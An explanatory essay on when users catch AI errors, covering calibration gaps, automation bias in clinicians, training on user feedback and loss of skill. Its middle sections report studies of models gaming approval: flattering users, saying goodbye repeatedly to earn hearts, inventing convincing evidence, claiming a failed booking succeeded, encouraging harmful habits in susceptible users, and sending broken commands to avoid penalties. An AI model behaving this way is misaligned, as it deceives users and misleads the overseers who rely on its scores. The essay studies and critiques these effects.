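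The hallucination tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) use only conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI again warns against reading the results as everyday error rates. Testing on hard cases is useful because researchers can measure little when a model rarely fails. But flagged conversations contain only errors that somebody noticed, so they are a poor guide to the errors users miss.

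### Why an average isn't enough

Even with an accurate, current error rate, the bookkeeper would not know which answers to check. Suppose 2% of the answers she gets are wrong overall, but the rate is 8% for the 20 foreign invoices in every hundred and 0.5% for the 80 domestic ones. If she knows only the overall rate, she checks all 100 and comes out $100 ahead. If she knows the separate rates, she checks only the foreign invoices and comes out $380 ahead.

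Real error rates vary much more than this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and gave no specific answer to the other 52%. When it did answer, it was wrong more than half the time. An older model, o4-mini, declined only 1% and got 75% wrong. Someone who asks such obscure questions faces a far higher p than the averages for ChatGPT traffic suggest.

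Technical faults can raise a model's error rate further. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on questions about charts after removing the images. The model answered anyway in 54% of cases when the required format was loose, and in 88.8% when it was strict, such as a single whole number. A user whose chart failed to upload could get a precise-looking figure that the model made up, even though its average error rate is about 6%.

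The most useful information for a user is therefore a signal attached to the individual answer. A model gives such a signal when it declines to answer. The two models had almost the same accuracy on SimpleQA, but gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers because it declined more often.

### The calibration gap

Models often have some internal measure of how likely an answer is to be right, but users see little of it. The calibration gap is the difference between how reliable users think an answer is and how reliable the system's own signals suggest it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap in experiments with 301 people.

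The researchers first measured the models' confidence. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to its chosen letter relative to the other letters. For trivia questions, they had a small version of GPT-4o write an answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". Participants then read each question with the model's answer and explanation, but did not see these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

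Steyvers and colleagues compared the two kinds of confidence in two ways. The first, calibration error, measures how far confidence is from accuracy. To calculate it, they sorted answers into bands by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If people give the answers in a band an average 90% chance of being right and only 60% are right, the gap for that band is 30 percentage points.

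The second, called AUC, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Participants had a much larger calibration error than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they trusted the answers too much. Their AUC was also lower, at about 0.59 or 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not measurably better at judging the model's answers on it.

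For a user deciding what to check, being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones is a bigger problem than trusting all answers too much. A user with too much trust checks too few answers, and a general warning that AI makes mistakes might correct that. But the warning lowers her confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so she still doesn't know which ones to check.

In a second set of experiments, participants saw long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words), or a single sentence with the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted the answer more when the text was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence.

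The wording also had a strong effect. People trusted an answer least when it began with "I am not sure", more with "I am somewhat sure", and most with "I am sure". The researchers first varied this wording regardless of the model's real confidence. They then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match that confidence, to estimate what would happen if it always did. Both the calibration gap and the gap in AUC narrowed. However, no participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, and people might respond differently once they got used to one.

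Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their answers did not improve when the wording matched the model's confidence. They were better at recognizing when the model was probably wrong, but most didn't know enough to find the right answer themselves.

These models are old, and the researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The gap may therefore be a different size today, but I expect the basic problem to persist wherever good and bad answers are both written fluently.

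### Which confidence signals users can see

Chat users normally do not see these probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues obtained them through APIs, but some providers did not offer them even there when Cai's team did its survey in March 2025. This may have changed since.

Token probabilities would be of limited use to the tenant anyway. A summary of her lease has hundreds of them, one for each word or piece of a word, but none is the probability that the summary is complete. A developer could ask the model whether the summary covers every important clause and read the probability of "yes", much as the researchers did with trivia. But this may not work as well for a thirty-page lease as for a two-word answer.

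The tenant can ask the chatbot how sure it is. Earlier research that Steyvers and colleagues cite found such stated confidence less accurate than the model's internal probabilities, but asking takes almost no effort.

### Professionals given wrong advice

Most of the people in those experiments had no expertise in the subjects. Professionals have that expertise, but wrong advice from a machine still misleads them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

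According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate comes from a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

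| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study probably exaggerates how often this would happen in a clinic, since few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. But a more reliable tool would give radiologists more reason to trust it.

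The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a newer trial, which compared physicians who received flawed recommendations from a language model with physicians who received error-free ones. All the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the recommendations. *Trust or Verify?*, which appears to be the trial's registration, names ChatGPT-4o as the tool and gives dates from May to July 2025.

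The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower, according to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter. The difference was 18.3 points for their first-choice diagnosis.

The newsletter attributes the drop to AI exposure, but both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show how the physicians would have done alone. If they would have scored 75% without AI advice, the good advice added about ten points and the flawed advice took away only about four. The trial also doesn't support the newsletter's conclusion that education isn't the problem. Every physician had training, so it can't show whether untrained ones would have done worse.

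*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below baseline. Wrong advice can therefore harm a professional's judgement.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct answers. When the suggested mammogram rating was right, the radiologists still gave a wrong rating about a fifth of the time. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of the last 40 scans right and the very experienced ones about 71%, compared with 70% for accepting every suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists accepted too many wrong suggestions and rejected too many right ones, so telling them to be more sceptical would have reduced the first error but increased the second.

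*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 50 physicians, found a similar loss of good advice. One group could use a language model as well as conventional resources, and the other had only the latter. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference too small to rule out chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

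The physicians gained little from a model that outperformed them on these cases. They may have read good answers and rejected them, or they may have asked the model worse questions than the researchers did and so never seen the good answers. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

Mistaken corrections add a cost that the simple checking rule leaves out. If f is the chance that a check replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and that mistake also costs L, the rule becomes

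d × p × L > c + f × (1 − p) × L

Suppose the bookkeeper wrongly "corrects" 1% of the right answers she checks. At an error rate of 2%, each check still prevents an average loss of $6, but it costs $5 of her time and an average of $4.90 in new mistakes. The error rate at which checking breaks even roughly doubles, to 3.3%.

Users who lack the relevant knowledge can make a model's answers less accurate by correcting them. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, but the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

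### Missing information, effort or knowledge

These studies involve different obstacles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| What the user lacks | How it affects the rule | What happens to the tenant | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | She misjudges p | She doesn't know that the chatbot often drops clauses from scanned leases | A warning on the answers most likely to be wrong |
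| Effort | c is too high, or she doesn't bother | She could find the renewal clause but never opens the lease | A link from each line of the summary to the clause behind it |
| Knowledge | d is low and f may be high | She reads the clause and doesn't realise that it renews the lease | Advice from someone who understands leases |

When users make little effort to check an answer, it is often because checking is hard. The medical education review reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, as the checking rule predicts when c rises. A link to the source makes checking easier, while a longer explanation may only make the answer more persuasive. The same review notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

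It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone which obstacle caused users to miss an error. Users who check polished documents less, as Anthropic's data suggested, may take the polish as a sign that p is low or may just find checking tedious. The physicians who followed flawed advice may have accepted it without examining it, or examined it and found it convincing. An experiment could separate these explanations by warning one group when a case is doubtful, paying another for accuracy, and comparing both with a group that gets neither.

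Information can still help a user who lacks knowledge if someone else can help her. The participants in the confidence experiments had no such help, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did them little good. The tenant can hire a lawyer. Suppose the lawyer charges $300 and would find 95% of omissions, while reading the lease herself would take $90 worth of her time and find only 20%. If the chance of a costly omission is one in twelve, hiring the lawyer leaves her about $1,280 better off on average, while reading the lease herself leaves her only about $240 better off. If the chance is 1%, neither is worth the cost.

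## Does training on user feedback make errors harder to notice?

It can, because training on approval discourages only the errors that raters notice. How often this happens in real products is less clear. The best-documented commercial case involved flattery, not factual mistakes, and the main experiment on factual mistakes has serious flaws.

### How approval becomes training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works as a loop:

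1. Users or paid raters choose the better of two answers, or give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. A common method gives each answer a score r and assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A lead of one point then means that about 73% of people prefer A.
3. The assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.
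4. The company releases the new version, and users' reactions to it can feed the next round.

Companies usually combine user approval with other training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and explains that the relative weight of these signals shapes the model's behaviour.

Who rates the answers also matters. A company can give paid raters written guidelines, reference material and time to check. Users know what they wanted, but they are unpaid and have little reason to check an answer before rating it.

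### When a wrong answer earns more

Suppose many tenants with the same lease ask whether they can leave when the first term ends. The correct answer is that the lease renews for three years unless they give six months' notice. Few people enjoy reading this, and 60% give it a thumbs-up. The wrong answer is a friendly "yes, you're free to go". It gets a thumbs-up from 90% of the tenants who don't notice the mistake and 10% of those who do. If s is the share who notice, the wrong answer's approval rate is

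0.9(1 − s) + 0.1s = 0.9 − 0.8s

The wrong answer gets more approval than the correct answer's 60% whenever s, the share of tenants who notice the error, is below 37.5%. If one tenant in five notices, the wrong answer gets 74% approval and training favours it. If half notice, it gets 50% and training favours the correct answer. The same process can therefore make a model more accurate on questions users can check and less accurate on those they can't. This can happen even when the reward model predicts approval correctly in both cases.

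Errors can become harder to notice even when training makes the model better. Say that users catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and compare a model before training with two possible results (all these figures are invented):

| Per 100 answers | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors users catch | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 4 | 6.2 | 62% | 3.8 |
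| After, if subtle errors stay the same | 1 | 4 | 1.7 | 34% | 3.3 |
| After, if subtle errors increase | 1 | 7 | 2.3 | 29% | 5.7 |

The catch rate falls by about half in both cases, but users are better off in one and worse off in the other. Complaints would fall sharply either way, so the provider can't tell which case it is in by counting them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's own user data led it to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it withdrew the update within days. The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including an added reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

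Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions about things like maths, coding and personality. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

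By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first attributed the episode to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account published on 2 May, it said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the thumbs signal alone, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

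The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the new training signal, it largely measured whether users liked the answers. If liking an answer is a bad guide to its quality, a model trained on likes will still pass a test based on likes. The expert testers could sense a problem because they were comparing the model with how OpenAI wanted it to behave. Flattery this heavy was also easy to recognise once many people had used the model, but a milder shift might have lasted much longer.

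### Meta's heart reactions

Meta has published a cleaner test of one approval signal, the heart that users of its Meta AI chatbot can leave on an answer. Users leave one on about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts. They then randomly assigned users to one of the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

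| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million answers. A separate reward model, trained on expert raters' preferences, produced the helpfulness score. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is too favorable a description of the version that lost 16%.

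Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye over and over to people who hadn't finished talking. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

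Han and colleagues didn't report whether the answers became less accurate, so their experiment shows that approval training can lower quality as experts judge it, but not that the training hides mistakes. They found the goodbyes by reading answers and counting how often a word appeared. If training had made wrong answers sound more certain, reading the answers would have been much less likely to reveal the change.

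### Do people become worse judges of correctness?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested directly whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

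For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. They had too few human ratings for the programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, to imitate what a hurried reviewer would check.

They then hired 35 people to judge answers about the passages, allowing three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more money for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

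| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Catch rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The catch rate here is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators did not approve, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. It includes cases where the evaluator was undecided.

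Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while accuracy barely changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so lack of effort doesn't explain why they caught a smaller share of errors. Those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test an evaluator wrote for them. On the passages, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often.

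These numbers need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages to 482 tokens during training, although the average passage had about 5,000. In roughly 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

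Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer Llama model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the missing text again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely rose above chance, though the pattern of the score rising while accuracy fell did not return. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. In the programming version, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the prompts, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if this truncation explained most of the effect.

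Wen's team replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They pointed out that many companies cut off long texts during training and that people with limited time can't check a long source for every answer.

Their reply is partly convincing. A reward model that scores an argument without the passage is much like a tenant who rates a summary without reading her lease, so the experiment represents casual user feedback fairly well, but careful paid rating badly. However, hiding most of the passage from the assistant has no similar justification, because a chatbot that summarises a lease normally receives the lease. We therefore can't use the passage results to estimate the size of the effect in ordinary training. The programming result deserves more weight, though nobody has rerun that experiment with the problems fixed.

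Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were correct instead of answers that looked correct. These models became more accurate, and they misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the reward signal causes the problem, and that a provider with the resources to check answers properly can avoid much of it.

### Treating susceptible users differently

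In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Carroll is also one of the critics of Wen's experiment.

In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Travellers would discover a missing ticket by the time they reached the airport,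 but they might never suspect the weather advice.

In another scenario, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits such as drug use. Only 2% of the users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging the habit. The chatbot learned to encourage these users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

Overall satisfaction figures would hide this behaviour. If the harmful advice raises approval among the 2% from 40% to 90% (invented figures), average approval rises by one percentage point, which the provider sees as a small improvement. Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the behaviour, because the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on them as it had before the training. When the researchers mixed in ordinary safety training, these scores improved but the harmful behaviour mostly remained.

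The study used simulated users, and the researchers wrote descriptions of them that hinted at how easily they could be led. The model still targeted susceptible users when the researchers removed explicit statements that users were gullible. The study is good evidence that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how common susceptible users are or whether any commercial model behaves this way.

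### Evidence from newer models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how RLHF affected four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading with true statements. After training, more than 80% of answers got the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. All four kinds became more common in a test based on shopping advice. Paltering is especially hard for users to catch because checking each sentence would turn up nothing false.

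Recent commercial models are still sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. The 49% is a relative increase, so if humans affirmed 40% of the actions, the models would affirm about 60%.

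Cheng and colleagues report that, in three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and try to repair it. In two experiments described in the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants also rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. These results concern advice on personal conflicts, where "correct" is harder to define than in a lease. But they show that real users reward the behaviour that makes them less likely to question themselves, which the feedback loop depends on.

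### Personalisation

A product with memory can give the model information about the user from earlier conversations. If a chatbot has stored the tenant's plan to sell her business in two years, that plan is a reason to put the renewal clause at the top of the summary. But if it has also stored that she is excited about the shop and dislikes bad news, that could lead it to play the clause down.

There is little direct evidence on stored profiles. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it gave no figures and said it had no evidence of a broad increase. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to treat users differently based on clues about their character, and a stored profile could supply such clues. They warn that a user's own feedback might even train a model to behave harmfully only with that user. None of these studies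 tested whether real stored profiles make wrong answers more persuasive. Cheng's results suggest that a model can influence people without a profile, because one conversation was enough to change what they intended to do.

A provider could measure the effect by asking the model the same questions with memory on and off and comparing how often it agrees with the user. Some of the questions should include a false belief stated by the user. Users could then rate both sets of answers without knowing which was which. The tenant can run a small version of this test by asking about her lease again in a chat without memory, though a single difference might be due to chance.

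Personalisation also makes it harder for users to check answers by comparing them with each other's. If the tenant's friend asks the same question about the same lease and gets a different answer, neither of them can tell whether the model varied by chance or adapted to what it had stored about them. An outside tester with a new account would not see either user's version of the chatbot.

### How much do feedback, testing and reputation help?

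User feedback also exposes faults, including some that it caused. It helped OpenAI recognise the problem with GPT-4o within days, and programmers' complaints led Anthropic to find the faults in Claude Code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an even faster cycle at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours.

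Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The training software ignored tool calls that failed because of a malformed command, so the model learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed the second problem when monitoring showed the model making fewer and fewer edits, and they corrected the scoring in both cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that users with real work to do are hard to fool, so each such trick reveals a flaw in the training to the engineers.

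There is good evidence that training on user feedback reduces faults that users notice or that show up in the logs, but only weak evidence that it reduces other faults. In an A/B test, Cursor's training increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. But users also keep code with a security hole they haven't noticed, and they don't complain about it. Similarly, in Anthropic's disempowerment study, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave those conversations above-average ratings.

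Tests can catch sycophancy that user ratings miss, because their results don't depend on whether anyone liked the reply. A tester can ask a question with a known answer, add a mistaken opinion from the user, and see whether the model changes its answer to agree. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on good A/B results when it released a sycophantic update. In May, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results looked good.

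A promise to test is weaker evidence than published results, and passing a test isn't conclusive, since Williams's manipulative models passed public tests. Cheng found that sycophancy was still widespread among leading models. But Anthropic's preference model had little effect on the share of disempowering answers in the test described earlier, so a carefully built reward model doesn't necessarily make this problem worse.

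Accurate answers should also help a provider's commercial reputation, at least when users eventually find out whether an answer was right. But the available evidence on what brings users back partly conflicts with this. Participants in Cheng's experiments wanted to return to the sycophantic model, and Meta found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The experiments were too short to show whether participants would change their minds, and Meta's finding is only a correlation.

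OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with errors that users discover within weeks or months, but not with a renewal clause that the tenant discovers years after she rated the summary.

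## Does relying on AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

People who use AI for a task can end up less able to do it alone. The evidence for this is fairly good for people still learning the task and much weaker for people who already know it. Most of the studies measured what people can do without AI, which isn't quite the same as how many of an AI's mistakes they catch.

### Bainbridge's argument

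In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. She wrote mainly about process plants where machines did much of the routine control, while operators watched the system and took over when something went wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge warned that a skilled operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become inexperienced again. Operators also tend to take over when the plant is already in trouble, so they need more skill than usual.

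Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge argued that people come to understand a process only by working on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. The first people to supervise an automated plant are its former manual operators, who bring their old skills, but their successors may never have run it by hand.

People can therefore lack the skill to supervise a machine because they lost it or because they never acquired it. A property lawyer who lets an AI read every lease for five years may lose some of her ability to spot a bad clause. A trainee at her firm who does the same may never develop that ability. The shop tenant has no such ability to lose, but relying on a chatbot may stop her from learning it.

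To detect a loss of skill, researchers need to test experienced people without AI before and after a period of using it. To find out whether AI prevents learning, they need to compare learners who had AI with learners who didn't, and test both groups without it.

Bainbridge also described a problem that practice alone can't solve. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable.

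Bainbridge's argument may apply less to AI than to process plants. Chatbot users can do part of the work themselves or question the result, so they may keep more of their skill than operators who only watch. Bainbridge also reasoned from earlier studies and examples and didn't measure how fast skills fade, so estimates of the size of the effect have to come from newer research.

### Programmers learning a new library

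*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help stops programmers from learning. The 52 participants regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct solutions to both tasks. All participants then took a quiz without AI.

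The quiz tested finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts behind the library, skills the researchers considered important for supervising AI. It didn't ask anyone to write code, since programmers can easily fix small syntax errors with a web search.

The programmers who had used AI scored about 50% on average, compared with about 65% for the others. (Anthropic, where the researchers worked, gives 67% in the text of its summary, but the paper's gap of 4.15 points out of 27 fits 65%.) The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random programmer from the group without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

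The AI users gained little in return. They averaged about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But all of them finished the second task, while four people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise errors. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it deserves less weight than the overall result, but it is the result most relevant to checking, because a programmer needs to debug when an AI writes faulty code.

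The researchers assigned people at random, so the experiment supports the claim that access to AI caused programmers to learn less from these tasks. It doesn't show how long the difference would last, because the quiz came right after a short session. The researchers also paid a flat fee and told participants to work as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to study the code. A programmer who expected to use Trio for years might have taken more care, although deadlines at work create similar pressure to work fast.

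Such experiments are hard to run because people use AI even when researchers ask them not to. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did, despite clearer warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that participants followed the rules.

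### Students who lost access to AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment in high-school mathematics, with about 1,000 students in three groups. One group practised with "GPT Base", a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and another with "GPT Tutor", which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks and notes. The practice sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper.

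During practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor did 127% better. All three groups then took an exam without AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group. These are relative differences, so if the control group had averaged 60 marks on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

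The researchers concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". Some copied its wrong answers without understanding them. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports a marked mismatch between how much students thought they had learned and how they performed. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment may have judged their learning more accurately, since those without AI rated their own learning higher than the AI users did.

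Anyone who saw only the practice sessions would have concluded that GPT Base was helping students learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this measurement problem the "stock–formation gap". Usage data shows people applying skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only for small numbers of people. The paper doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

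A provider that wanted to know whether its users were learning would have to test them without its own product.

### A larger test, and a smaller effect

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, an AI group solved 12 fraction problems with an assistant based on GPT-5, while a control group solved them without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%.

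Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose which participants to count. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group could pass this test by copying the assistant's answers. The exclusions, which included a few people who failed an attention check, removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were weak at fractions.

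Liu and colleagues fixed this in their second experiment by testing everyone before the assistant became available. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10% compared with 7%, but this difference could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report the same general pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

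These experiments don't show that AI destroyed an existing skill, because adults don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The control group may have done better because it had just practised on 11 problems, while many of the AI users had copied answers. The AI users may also have tried less hard once they lost the AI's help, especially since correct answers earned them no extra money.

The researchers tried to allow for this by giving the control group a sidebar of worked solutions and removing it at the same point. But participants had already seen those solutions, so losing them was probably less frustrating than losing an assistant that answered everything. The experiment supports the claim that using AI causes a small drop right afterward. The researchers say it is an open question whether such drops add up over months of use.

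### Asking for explanations instead of answers

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted 24 of them into six patterns of use.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
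| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33%. So using AI wasn't always associated with poor learning. The people who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result did best, but there were only two of them.

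The programmers in the last row asked the AI between 5 and 15 questions, took the longest and learned the least. They might look like careful users in usage data such as chat logs, because they kept returning to the answer and asking for checks, but they were asking the AI to do the checking for them.

The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the table can't show that asking for explanations caused better scores. People who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better at programming.

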